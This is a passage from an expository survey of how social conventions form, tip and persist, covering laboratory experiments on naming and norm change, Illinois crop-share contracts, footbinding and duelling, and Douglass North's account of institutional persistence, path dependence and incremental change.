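Schelling explained tipping, most fully in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), by supposing that people differ in how many others must act before they will. Among ten aggressive islanders, for example, one might become friendly whatever the others do, another once one person is friendly, a third once two people are, and so on up to the last, who waits for all nine others. The first person to change prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and soon everyone is friendly.

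Suppose instead that the islander who needed one friendly person needs two. The first person is friendly, nobody follows, and the island stays aggressive. The two islands are almost identical, so an observer who knew only the islanders' average threshold could not predict which would become friendly. If everyone had the same threshold of two-thirds, as Myerson's payoffs imply, nobody would switch until seven of the ten were friendly for some other reason.

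### Agreeing on a name

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, each participant met a random neighbour in a network, and both typed a name for the face. They earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Participants saw only their partners' choices and did not know how many people were playing.

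In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, more than 60% of players used the same name by round 12, and everyone did by rounds 20 to 22. On a ring where each person met only the nearest four, pairs in some groups chose the same name half the time as early as round 4, but the match rate never rose above 75% in 25 rounds. Several names remained in use, each in a different part of the ring, and no name was ever used by more than 45% of the players. Results were similar in groups of 48, and one group of 96 where anyone could meet anyone also agreed on a single name.

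This is consistent with Ellison's finding that local interaction speeds up change, because that finding depends on one action being safer than the other. Here all names paid the same, so a player on the border between two names had no reason to prefer either.

Because some names might have been popular from the start, Centola and Baronchelli also ran trials in which everyone chose from the same ten names in a shuffled order. The results were the same. They assigned people to positions at random, so shared backgrounds cannot explain why neighbours agreed. The experiment is good evidence that people can create a convention without a leader or any view of the whole group. It can't test stochastic stability, because players earned the same for agreeing on any name. Every convention was therefore equally hard to overturn, and the theory does not predict one over another.

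Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021), in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, found that large groups with no contact tended to sort unfamiliar things into similar categories, so chance does not always make separate groups diverge. Young's fifth pattern is probably most reliable for truly arbitrary choices.

### Overturning an established name

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues let ten groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name, then added confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the other players were using it. Two of the groups differed by a single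 confederate, and the new name spread to most players only in the group with the extra one.

A quarter is enough because players respond to small samples, as in Young's model. Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last twelve partners and gave the best reply, a rule that correctly predicted 80% of their choices. Under this rule, a player switches only when more than half of those twelve partners used the new name. If 15% of partners are confederates, the chance that seven or more of the last twelve were confederates is about 0.07%. With 25% it is about 1.4%, twenty times as high. Each convert then uses the new name too, which makes the next conversion more likely.

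The same arithmetic shows why friendliness is harder to introduce than aggression. If a quarter of the population is committed to aggression in an otherwise friendly market, about 16% of people would remember five or more aggressive partners out of twelve, enough to make aggression their best reply. If a quarter is committed to friendliness in an aggressive market, only about one person in 2,500 would remember the nine friendly partners needed to make friendliness strictly better.

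Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal, and in their model it is lower when people have shorter memories. The experiment supports the assumption in adaptive play that people respond to a limited record of the past. But the confederates were a determined minority, whereas stochastic stability depends on independent, short-lived errors. They succeeded without the authority that Myerson thought necessary, though they only replaced one name with another that was equally good.

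### Abandoning a norm that has become harmful

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most with 20 members. Students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm. Then, one by one, they began to earn more from green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the society choosing the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

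Let *b* be the extra amount that a player earns from her preferred colour and *p* the largest possible penalty. If a share *f* of the others has switched to green, a player who prefers green gains *b* by choosing it but expects to pay *p*(1 − 2*f*) more in penalties than if she chose blue. Setting the two equal gives the tipping threshold:

*f* = ½ − *b*/(2*p*).

Some players have to switch before the tipping threshold is reached. In the model, a player may do this if she thinks her own switch will bring the change forward by γ rounds, which lowers her personal threshold to ½ − (1 + γ)*b*/(2*p*). With a tipping threshold of 43%, a player will go first only if she expects to bring the change forward by about six rounds, while with a threshold of 23%, one round is enough.

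| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led the way | 43% | 3 of 6 |
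| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The norm changed in 12 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions, and the model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24. The researchers had estimated the distribution of γ from the same experiment, which makes a good fit easier, but the model still predicted well on half the conditions when they estimated the distribution from the other half.

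The other five conditions suggest that the threshold is only part of the explanation. All of them had the baseline threshold of 43%, but 16 of their 30 societies changed, compared with none of the six baseline societies. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to higher values of γ, but they inferred those values from the results. The poll is the most instructive case because it let people show each other what they wanted without changing the payoffs. Schelling would have expected such a public signal to work. Instant feedback probably did little because it quickly showed would-be leaders that hardly anyone was following.

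People who moved early tended to be more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming. Even where the norm changed, most of them earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue. When players could set the penalties themselves, they raised them over time, especially after paying a large one.

By the end, green was better for everybody, and overturning blue would have taken fewer people than overturning green. If errors were equally likely, green would be the stochastically stable convention, but all six baseline societies kept to blue for the whole session. The theory describes a much longer period, so this result isn't evidence against it.

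### Bargaining with a programmed seller

Edoardo Gallo's experiment comes closest to testing stochastic stability, because it varied something that should change which convention is stable. Six human buyers each bargained with the same computerised seller over 17 tokens for 50 rounds. Buyer and seller made their demands simultaneously. Each got what they demanded if the total was at most 17, and otherwise both got nothing. Gallo chose 17 so that nobody could demand exactly a half or a third.

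Before each demand, a buyer saw a sample of the seller's recent demands on the buyer's neighbours in a network, two for each neighbour. In 95% of cases the seller gave the best reply to a sample of eight past demands by buyers, and in the rest the seller demanded a random amount.

In Young's bargaining model, the buyers with the least information weaken the position of all buyers. A buyer who sees eight demands can treat an unusually high one as an exception, but for a buyer who sees only two, it is half of the evidence, and he may lower his own demand. The seller then learns to expect more. In Gallo's regular network, every buyer had four neighbours and saw eight demands. In the star, one buyer was connected to the other five, who each saw only two demands. Buyers in the star should therefore settle for less than buyers in the regular network.

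According to Young, a norm formed in 11 of 13 trials, after 33 rounds on average. A norm counted as formed when at least five of the six buyers made the same demand for four rounds in a row. Over the last ten rounds, buyers in the regular network demanded about 10% more than those in the star. The published version, *Communication Networks in Markets* (Gallo 2020), reports four treatments and also finds that buyers do better in networks that are dense or in which people have similar numbers of connections.

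The theory correctly predicts the direction of the difference, whereas a theory based only on positive feedback would not. But Gallo built one side's best replies and its 5% error rate into the program, so the experiment tests only whether human buyers fit the model. The norms also varied widely, giving buyers from 9 to 14 tokens. These are all more than half, perhaps because the buyers knew how the seller worked and some saw they could gain by holding out. Fifty rounds are too few to show whether groups would leave some norms more readily than others.

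### Crop shares in Illinois

Outside the laboratory, the most detailed evidence concerns farmers who pay their landlords with part of the crop. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, analysed 935 such contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois tenants. Nearly all gave the tenant half, three-fifths or two-thirds of the crop. In the north of the state, 95% gave the tenant half. In the south, 54% gave two-thirds, 31% three-fifths and 14% half.

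Southern land is poorer on average, so tenants there need a larger share to earn a comparable income. But the best farms in a county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst, and northern landlords and tenants still divide the crop equally on almost all of them. Southern tenants also usually get a larger share than northern tenants on equally good soil, even though average wages are lower in the south.

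Young and Burke explain this with a model in which landlords care about both rent and local custom. In the version in Young's review, a landlord values a contract at

(1 − *x*)*s* + γ*k*,

where *x* is the tenant's share, *s* is the farm's expected output, *k* is the number of neighbouring farms with the same contract and γ (unrelated to the γ in the colour experiment) is the value of matching one neighbour. Suppose a farm produces 90, matching a neighbour is worth 5, and a tenant would accept either half or two-thirds. Half leaves the landlord 45 and two-thirds leaves him 30. If all four neighbours give two-thirds, that contract is worth 30 + 20 = 50 to him, so he follows them. If even one neighbour gives half, he does better by giving half too.

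If landlords choose by the logit rule, the long-run probability of any pattern of contracts is proportional to

e^(β(*R* + γ*C*)),

where *R* is the total rent, *C* is the number of neighbouring pairs with the same contract and β is higher when landlords make fewer mistakes. The most likely patterns have regions of uniform contracts, each roughly suited to its average soil, with sharp borders between them, as in Illinois.

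Landlords could be making up for equal shares through other contract terms. There is little sign of this in the north, where almost all tenants who get half the corn also pay for half the fertiliser. Terms vary more among those who get two-thirds, about a third of whom buy all the fertiliser. Differences in contracts still affect tenants' incomes. Young and Burke (2000) found in *The Terms of Agricultural Contracts* that tenants keep about a third of the extra surplus from better soil, although competition between tenants should have passed all of it to the landlord. This is probably not because better land attracts better farmers, since Burke later found that tenants on better land were no more productive than its soil would imply.

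Allen and Lueck (2007), in *Customs and Incentives in Contracts*, offer a rival explanation that does not depend on custom. A tenant who pays a fixed rent keeps the whole crop, so he works hard, but he also overworks soil that he does not own. Sharing the crop weakens both incentives. Suppose the tenant bears only 1/*m* of the cost of wearing out the soil. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best share for him is

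½ + 1/(2*m*).

The formula gives two-thirds if *m* is 3 and three-fifths if *m* is 5, and never less than half. It does not by itself explain why shares are nearly always simple fractions, which Allen and Lueck attribute to similar problems with a large number of inputs.

Very few tenants in Young and Burke's North American data get less than half, as the formula implies. But in a survey of West Bengal that they cite, a third was one of the three most common shares for tenants.

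Allen and Lueck's best evidence against custom comes from farms that pay rent in cash. In Nebraska and South Dakota, three shares account for 94% of crop-share contracts for row crops, while farmers paying cash reported 140 different rents per acre. Young and Burke had suggested that custom might govern cash rents too, but these figures make that unlikely. A defender of custom could reply that there are many more round sums of money than simple fractions.

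The survey covers a single year, so it cannot show how long the shares have lasted or whether they ever tipped. Farmers in the same region may also have relied on the same advisers. An agency ran the survey to improve its advice to farmers, and if earlier advice had recommended the usual shares, landlords could have adopted them without copying each other. Young and Burke did not estimate γ, so the data do not establish how strongly farmers influence each other. The uniform regions fit a model of stochastic stability, but other kinds of local influence or an unmeasured difference between the regions could also produce them.

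### Separating influence from shared circumstances

Studies of contraception deal with this problem more directly. Kaivan Munshi and Jacques Myaux followed women in 70 villages in Bangladesh for 11 years. Hindu and Muslim women in the same village had access to the same clinics, but a woman's use of contraception rose only with its use in her own religious group. Anything that affected the whole village equally would have linked her use to that of both groups.

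Even so, women may have been learning from their friends whether contraceptives were safe, instead of following a norm. Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in Kenya by measuring how many of a woman's friends knew each other. Close-knit friends offer less independent information but can exert more pressure. In isolated areas, women with close-knit friends were less likely to use contraception when few of their friends did, and more likely once over 71% did. That looks like social pressure, though people may also choose friends who resemble them.

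Feedback can also come from skill. American doctors in different regions treat the same conditions differently, and this seems to be partly because they follow their colleagues. But doctors also get better at whatever treatment they use most, so a patient may be right to prefer the treatment most common locally.

#### Retirement at 65

Retirement at 65 is a weak example of a convention. American social security originally encouraged people to retire at that age. In the early 1960s, a change in the law made expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, but unusually many people kept retiring at exactly 65 until well into the 1990s. Young thinks people had come to see 65 as the normal age to retire.

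But other rules also used the age of 65. Medicare, the public health insurance programme, has covered Americans from 65 since 1966, and many employers could force people to retire at 65 until Congress restricted the practice in 1978. People may also have used 65 as a convenient number without caring when anyone else retired, in which case there would be no feedback. The pattern is evidence of persistence, but it provides almost no evidence about stochastic stability.

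#### Foot binding

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, leaving women barely able to walk, and then almost all stopped within a generation. Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that binding was an equilibrium of the marriage market. As long as most families wanted brides with bound feet, a family that stopped on its own risked leaving its daughter unmarried, even if nobody liked the practice.

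Imperial bans on footbinding had repeatedly failed. Reformers then founded "natural foot societies", whose members promised to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet. Members' daughters could then marry other members' sons, so these families could give up footbinding together without waiting for most of the country to do the same.

The long persistence and sudden end of footbinding in China fit the theory well. But the end also coincided with the fall of the empire, a ban by the new republic and changes in women's work. Earlier bans had failed, which suggests that a law was not enough by itself, and the later ban may have worked because opinion had already shifted. Mackie's account supports positive feedback, but organised pledges are not the random errors in Young's model, and a single transition cannot show which convention would prevail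 in the long run.

#### Duelling

A European gentleman who refused a challenge risked losing his honour, so many fought duels they would rather have avoided. France tried and failed nine times in the nineteenth century to enforce a ban on duelling. Legislators and journalists were best placed to lead a change, but they were among those with the most to lose by refusing to fight.

Besides coordination, such customs may last because people hide their dislike of them or wrongly believe that few others share it, as *Modelling social norms* points out. If so, simply learning what others think could bring rapid change, as the poll did in the colour experiment.

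In duelling, rapiers replaced broadswords by the late 1500s and pistols replaced rapiers in the eighteenth century, and each change made duels deadlier. The French later returned to rapiers, with rules that limited serious injury, while the English and Americans kept pistols. In Sam Jindani's model, the countries' histories of duelling differ because the death rate was lower in France and French attitudes continued to support the code of honour.

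The two countries may therefore have diverged because their circumstances differed, rather than by chance. The French case also shows that people can keep a norm by making it less harmful to follow. A model with only two actions, to duel or not, leaves out this possibility.

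## Why institutions persist in North's account

In the colour experiment, some societies kept to blue for a whole session after green had become better for everybody. In his 1990 book, North tried to explain the same kind of persistence in countries over centuries. According to Telles's *Pursuing a Grand Theory* (2024), in the early 1970s North treated institutions as efficient arrangements that appear once their benefits exceed their costs, but he abandoned this view over the following decade.

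### Rules, players and enforcement

North defines institutions as the constraints people devise to shape their dealings with one another. He compares them to the rules of a team sport, and organisations to the teams. *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time* (North, 2005) lists firms, trade unions, political parties, legislatures and universities as examples of organisations. Each is a group of people with a common purpose, which they can pursue within the rules or by trying to change them.

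Formal rules include constitutions, statutes, common law and contracts. They form a hierarchy in which the higher rules are usually harder to change. A landlord and a tenant can agree on a new crop share between themselves, but they need a legislature to change tenancy law.

Informal constraints are norms, customs and codes of conduct. Some are conventions like keeping right, which North regards as self-enforcing. Others are unwritten additions to formal rules, such as the customary powers of committee chairs in the US Congress. Some are standards that people impose on themselves, and others are followed because of what people will think, as duelling was. Alexander Hamilton wrote out his reasons for refusing to duel the night before, but fought Aaron Burr anyway.

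North thinks informal constraints govern most of daily life, even in countries with elaborate laws. He cites Robert Ellickson's study of Shasta County, California, where neighbours almost never went to court over damage by stray cattle.

Enforcement can come from a person's own conscience, from retaliation by the other party, or from a third party such as the community or the state. (Critics object that enforcers are players too, with interests of their own.)

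### Transaction costs and the need for a third party

Transaction costs are the costs of measuring what is exchanged and of enforcing agreements. A house buyer can easily check the size of the house, but not what it will cost to maintain, how the neighbours behave or whether a stranger has a claim to it. The buyer pays for legal advice, title insurance and searches, and offers less if doubts remain. Good institutions reduce these costs, but others, such as pointless inspections, increase them.

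Total transaction costs can grow even as each exchange becomes cheaper, because people who specialise have to trade more. North (1991), in *Institutions*, reports that the share of the American economy devoted to transacting rose from 25% of gross national product in 1870 to 45% in 1970.

People can often trade without a court if they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose an honest deal earns a merchant 10, while running off with the goods earns 50 but ends all his future trade. Let δ be the probability, after each deal, that there will be another. Honesty is then worth

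10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ),

which is at least 50 only if δ is at least 0.8. Villagers who will be neighbours for life easily meet this condition, but strangers in a port may not.

News of the fraud also has to reach the merchant's future partners. If δ is 0.9, honesty pays only if they find out at least four times in nine. Medieval merchants dealt with this by employing relatives, publishing codes of conduct and refusing to trade with known cheats. Such a system works only if people can learn who has cheated and somebody has a reason to punish him.

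North believes that voluntary arrangements can support quite complex trade, but not a modern economy in which strangers make long-term agreements about goods that are hard to assess. Such an economy needs a third party with the power to coerce, and a state can police agreements much more cheaply than many private enforcers could. But a state strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to seize property. England reduced this danger after 1688, when Parliament gained supremacy over the crown, but North admits that nobody knows how to create a reliable enforcer deliberately.

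### Institutional equilibrium

North says institutions are in equilibrium when, given everyone's bargaining strength and the existing agreements, nobody would gain by devoting resources to changing those agreements. People may dislike the rules and still find that changing them isn't worth the resources it would take.

In North's account, players can spend resources to change the game, which a Nash equilibrium takes as given. Let *G* be the value of a new rule to a person, *C* what that person would have to spend trying to obtain it, and *q* the amount by which trying would raise the chance of getting it. The person will leave the existing rule alone if *qG* is less than *C*. North gives no formula, but he describes this kind of calculation.

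Suppose that 100 people live on Myerson's aggressive island and each earns 20 a day. A court that fined every aggressor 25 would make friendliness the better choice even against an aggressor, since aggression would then earn −5 and friendliness 0. Everyone would be friendly and earn 50, so the islanders would gain 3,000 a day between them. A court that cost 2,000 a day would therefore be worth having. But no islander would pay 2,000 to gain 30, so if they cannot organise a collection, the island stays aggressive.

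Suppose a chief can tax everyone 25 a day to pay for the court. The islanders would keep 25 each, which is more than the 20 they earn now, and the chief would make a profit of 500. Mutual aggression is still a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but the island is no longer in institutional equilibrium, because the chief gains by changing the rules. But if he already earned 600 a day selling weapons to the islanders, he would leave the rules alone.

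North's definition therefore explains how a rule can last even though changing it would benefit people as a whole. The definition is also hard to test, because without independent measures of the costs and of people's bargaining strength, one can say that any surviving rule must have been too costly to change. North concedes that many transaction costs, such as bribes and time spent queuing, are hard to measure.

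### Four sources of increasing returns

North borrows part of his explanation from research on technology. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard because of its early lead, although a better layout was available. The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a general theory of how small events can decide which of two technologies prevails when there are increasing returns, a form of positive feedback. Arthur listed four reasons why increasing returns might occur, and North thinks all of them apply to institutions.

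- **Setup costs.** Americans had to hold a convention, draft a constitution and persuade the states to ratify it. They could then apply it to new states and new disputes at little extra cost, whereas replacing it would have meant paying the setup costs again.
- **Learning.** Organisations become good at whatever the rules reward. In the bazaars of North Africa, where there are no published prices and weights are only partly standardised, traders prosper by haggling well and knowing more than the other party. Those skills would be worth less in a market with clear prices.
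- **Coordination.** American mortgage lenders, title insurers and estate agents all base their contracts on the same property law. Each of them makes that law more useful to the others.
- **Adaptive expectations.** The more people sign contracts that rely on a rule, the more confident others become that it will last. A farmer who sees his neighbours planting orchards under a new kind of land title is more likely to trust the title and plant one too.

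David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, similarly compares institutions to equipment. The shared codes and channels of communication that an organisation needs resemble durable machinery. He also stresses that a common history lets people form compatible expectations without central direction, which is close to Young's account of precedent.

Young's model includes coordination and a form of adaptive expectations, but not the gains people make by learning to live with a convention. Suppose the islanders get better at living with aggression, so that two aggressors who meet earn 30 each instead of 20. A person must now be three-quarters sure of a friendly partner, rather than two-thirds sure, before friendliness is worthwhile. If people sample twelve past plays, it takes nine errors to overturn aggression instead of eight. In North's account, a convention can therefore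 get harder to overturn with age even after it fills the record, which cannot happen in Young's model because the payoffs are fixed.

### Why increasing returns are not enough

Arthur thought that increasing returns could lock people into an inferior technology even in a competitive market. North doubts that increasing returns alone could do so for long. If bargaining were free, the islanders would agree to be friendly and share the gains. If people also received clear evidence about the results of their choices, they would correct mistaken beliefs about which rules worked best. North concludes that increasing returns lead to lasting inefficiency only if transactions are costly and people understand their situation poorly.

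North calls rules efficient if they produce economic growth. Political bargaining is especially difficult because politicians have to exchange support now for promises about later votes on different subjects. Voters have little reason to study complicated questions, and groups that prosper under the existing rules use their influence to protect those rules.

The second condition concerns what North calls mental models, the ideas people use to interpret the world. Experience does not always correct them. Suppose the islanders believe that their neighbours are aggressive by nature. Anyone who tries being friendly earns nothing, which seems to confirm the belief. But this would also happen if the neighbours were aggressive only because they expected aggression. The islanders could tell the two explanations apart only if many of them tried being friendly at the same time.

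North's example of a mistaken model is dependency theory, which blamed Latin America's poverty on its terms of trade with industrial countries. He argues that this theory justified policies that reinforced the existing institutions. Economists who think the theory was partly right would not accept the example, and North does little to refute the theory.

High transaction costs could keep the islanders aggressive even if everyone understood the game perfectly. Mistaken models matter more for explaining why people do not attempt a reform they could carry out, or choose one that makes things worse.

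### The Northwest Ordinance

Path dependence means that present options depend on earlier steps. North illustrates it with the Northwest Ordinance, which governed American expansion north of the Ohio River. Congress passed the ordinance in July 1787, while the Constitutional Convention was meeting. It let settlers own land outright and established rules for inheriting it. It also guaranteed trial by jury and religious freedom, prohibited slavery in the territory, and explained how a territory could govern itself and eventually become a state.

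The past limited the choice of these provisions but did not determine it. Most came from rules that the colonies had used during the previous 150 years. The drafters had to bargain over others, such as the size of the new states and the conditions for admitting them, because new members would weaken the existing states in Congress. North thinks the ban on slavery was probably part of a trade in which the Constitution counted three-fifths of the slaves when allocating seats.

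The ordinance then helped give people an interest in developing it further. Settlers acquired land, territories became states, and their representatives pressed for land laws that suited them. The procedure also spread far beyond the original territory. Of the 37 states that have joined the Union since the Constitution took effect, 31 were formed from organised territories.

North argues that the ordinance even limited the harm done by bad land laws in the nineteenth century. Because owners could easily sell, land could still reach people who would use it well, even if the government had first distributed it badly. This is plausible, but he does not estimate how much difference it made. The case is better evidence that useful rules can reinforce themselves than that harmful ones can.

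### Copying the US Constitution

North uses Latin America as an example of harmful persistence. Many newly independent countries there adopted versions of the US Constitution in the nineteenth century, but the results were very different from those in the United States.

English settlers founded their colonies during the century in which Parliament was challenging the crown, and most colonies developed assemblies and a good deal of local control. The American constitution built on this experience. Spain conquered its colonies while the representative assembly in Castile was losing influence, and governed them through a central bureaucracy that regulated political and economic life in detail. According to North, the wars of independence were largely a struggle over who would control this bureaucracy. Federal systems soon failed, and one country after another returned to central control.

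The new constitutions changed the formal rules but not the informal constraints, the enforcement or people's beliefs about government. Suppose another aggressive island copies the law that fines aggressors 25, but its officials collect only half of the fines, so an aggressor expects to lose 12.5. Against another aggressor, he still expects 7.5 from aggression and nothing from friendliness, so mutual aggression remains an equilibrium. The law does make friendliness easier to establish, because a person needs to be only a quarter sure of a friendly partner instead of two-thirds. But people who have always met with aggression will not be even that confident.

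The comparison is good evidence that similar formal rules can have different effects. It does not show how much of the difference came from informal constraints, because the two regions also differed in populations, labour systems and exports. It also does not show that Latin Americans could have had better institutions by making sacrifices they would have accepted.

### The dispute over lock-in

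That last point is central to the best-known criticism of path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they distinguish three cases:

| Their term | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree path dependence | An early choice lasts but does no harm | Parting one's hair on the left for life |
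| Second-degree path dependence | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Buying a machine shortly before an unforeseen improvement |
| Third-degree path dependence | People could have known of a better option that was worth its full cost, but did not take it | Keeping a poor keyboard when retraining would quickly pay for itself |

Only the last of these conflicts with standard economics, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, because if a change is worth more than it costs, somebody can profit by bringing it about.

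They test the argument on an example from Arthur. Technology A gives its first users a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. The first users choose A, which makes it more attractive to the next, and everyone ends up with A. B would have given a higher payoff once more than thirty people had adopted it.

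Liebowitz and Margolis point out that this result changes if somebody owns B. Suppose A and B are towns, 100 firms are looking for a site, and one person owns all the land in B. A firm could get 10 by being the first in A, so B's owner has to offer the first ten firms a subsidy of 6 each and the next ten a subsidy of 3 each, for a total of 90. B is worth more than 10 to each firm from the thirty-first onwards, and the owner can charge these firms up to 840 in total extra rent. The owner of A could offer subsidies too, but B's owner can outbid them because B creates more wealth in total.

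They also argue that there would be no problem if users knew all the payoffs and everyone's payoff depended on the final number of users, because everyone choosing B would be an equilibrium. This argument is weaker because everyone choosing A is also an equilibrium, since a lone user of B would get only 4. Myerson's islanders, for example, know their payoffs and can still be stuck in an aggressive equilibrium.

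#### The evidence from keyboards and video recorders

David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard would recover the cost within ten days of starting. Liebowitz and Margolis argued in 1990 that the historical evidence did not support the claim that the QWERTY keyboard was inferior.

They also dispute the common belief that VHS video recorders defeated a better format, Betamax. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. But its first cassettes held only an hour of recording, while VHS used larger cassettes that could hold a whole film. VHS was outselling Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977, and by 1983 Betamax had only 12% of the world market. Of four magazine reviews of picture quality, two favoured VHS, one favoured Betamax and one found no difference. Buyers abandoned the format with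 the early lead for one they preferred.

Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, notes that other favourite examples are also disputed, including the choice between alternating and direct current. Klein also finds David's later answer to his critics surprisingly weak.

#### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objects that his critics have confused a kind of process with a kind of outcome. He calls a random process path dependent if its long-run probabilities depend on its history, whether the outcome is good or bad. By this definition, Young's adaptive play is path dependent only if people never make errors.

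David also thinks the critics' strictest test is almost impossible to pass. It requires a change that would leave everyone better off even after paying all the costs of organising it, and sensible people would already have made such a change. He uses "locked in" to describe people who are in a self-sustaining equilibrium and cannot easily coordinate on another. Suppose moving to friendliness would cost the islanders 40 each and bring them benefits worth only 30 each. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that staying put is efficient. David would agree that moving is not worthwhile now, but would add that the islanders are still 30 each worse off than if they had started out friendly.

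This matters for policy because it may be easier to prevent a bad equilibrium than to escape one. Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that nobody can prevent a mistake that nobody can foresee. David's argument is therefore strongest where people can see early that a choice will be hard to reverse.

#### What the dispute means for institutions

Liebowitz and Margolis agree with North that markets with low transaction costs correct their mistakes, and that the cost of changing institutions can prevent improvements. They would count improvements blocked in this way as second-degree path dependence and would not call the result inefficient, but North would if the rules held back growth.

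The disagreement is over whether anyone can profit by introducing better rules, as the landowner profits by attracting firms to B. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for lock-in to inferior outcomes in private markets, but say that less is known about other settings. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that increasing returns are likely to be common in politics. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons: political results usually depend on collective action, institutions are numerous and closely connected, people in power can use their authority to gain more of it, and the complexity of politics makes it hard to tell what has gone wrong.

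North gives two reasons why many rulers have not chosen the rules that would create the most wealth, even though they have the most control over them and could tax that wealth. Better property rights may threaten powerful subjects whose support the ruler needs, and they may bring in less revenue if the resulting income is harder to tax.

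## How institutions change in North's account

Rules in institutional equilibrium last until something alters what people would gain or spend by changing them. The chief of the aggressive island left the rules alone because he earned 600 a day from selling weapons, more than the 500 he could make from a court. If iron becomes more expensive and his weapons bring in only 400 a day, he will gain by setting up the court.

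North thinks that most institutional change begins with a shift in relative prices. A relative price is normally what one good costs in terms of another, but North's use of the term also covers the ratio of land to labour, the cost of information, and technology, especially military technology. The only other source of change he allows is a change in tastes, which he admits economists know very little about. For example, he thinks the changing costs of work, leisure and contraception did much to reshape the family in the twentieth century but cannot fully explain how norms for women changed.

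### From a better bargain to a new rule

North's 1990 book describes the usual sequence:

1. A relative price changes.
2. One or both parties to an agreement see that they could do better under a different one.
3. They try to renegotiate.
4. If a higher rule prevents the new agreement, whoever would gain from it may spend resources on changing that rule.

If a norm stands in the way instead, people gradually stop following it and another replaces it.

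American squatters went through the whole sequence. After the Revolutionary War, the states gave people who had settled on public land without permission the first claim to it. When the federal government took over the land in the 1790s, it burned squatters out. But land was gaining value and the government spent little on enforcement, so people kept settling there. As North recounts in *Institutional Change*, squatters formed "claims clubs" to stop outsiders from bidding for their farms. They also gained allies in Congress as their territories became states. Between 1799 and 1830, Congress passed more than twenty acts that gave squatters in particular regions first claim to their land. It extended the right to all squatters in 1830 and made it permanent in 1841.

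The squatters broke the rule for decades before they got rid of it. In other cases people never reach the fourth step, because each waits for someone else to pay for the campaign or because an opponent controls what the legislature votes on.

### Entrepreneurs and organisations

In North's account, institutional change begins with entrepreneurs, his term for anyone who makes decisions for an organisation. An entrepreneur compares what the organisation's resources would earn under the existing rules with what they would earn if used to change the rules. The more a government's decisions affect people's incomes, the more those people will spend on lobbying, some of them only to protect what they already have.

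Existing institutions influence what entrepreneurs know. If piracy is the best way to get rich, ambitious people learn about naval warfare, shipping routes and the market for stolen goods. In the United States of the early twentieth century, some ambitious people learned chemistry instead. What people learn can have results that nobody expected. For example, pirates and their victims both want better warships, which may eventually put an end to piracy.

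Existing institutions also influence what entrepreneurs want, because their organisations developed under the current rules and may depend on them. A lawyer who specialises in land claims may welcome a new kind of claim, but probably not a system so simple that nobody needs a lawyer. North adds that reforms that change more rules at once create more losers, and therefore more opponents. For this reason, and because of the increasing returns discussed earlier, he expects most change to be incremental and to happen where resistance is weakest.

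In *Understanding the Process of Economic Change*, North (2005) argues that competition determines the pace of institutional change. Organisations with rivals have to keep learning, and they find new opportunities as they learn. A secure monopoly can survive without learning much, and North gives American public schools as an example.

Entrepreneurs act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Many American colonists thought that British policy after 1763 would ruin their economy. North thinks they were wrong, since Canada did very well inside the empire, but their belief still helped cause the Revolution.

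### The decline of serfdom

North's main example of incremental change is the end of serfdom in England. Serfs could not leave their lord's manor without his permission, and many owed him unpaid work. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed between 30% and 50% of the population, leaving lords short of tenants and labourers. In North's account, serfs used their stronger position to get better terms, and old customs lapsed. Serfs' holdings became copyhold, a more secure tenure based on the records of the manor court. Eventually they became land that people owned outright. He stresses that this happened over centuries, through thousands of small changes in agreements between lords and serfs.

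In *Servile migration and seigniorial reaction in England*, Raven (2025) looks at such dealings on two Essex manors, Great Waltham and High Easter, which belonged to one of the richest families in the country. At Great Waltham, a serf with thirty acres could owe the lord five stints of work a week, and seven at the height of the harvest.

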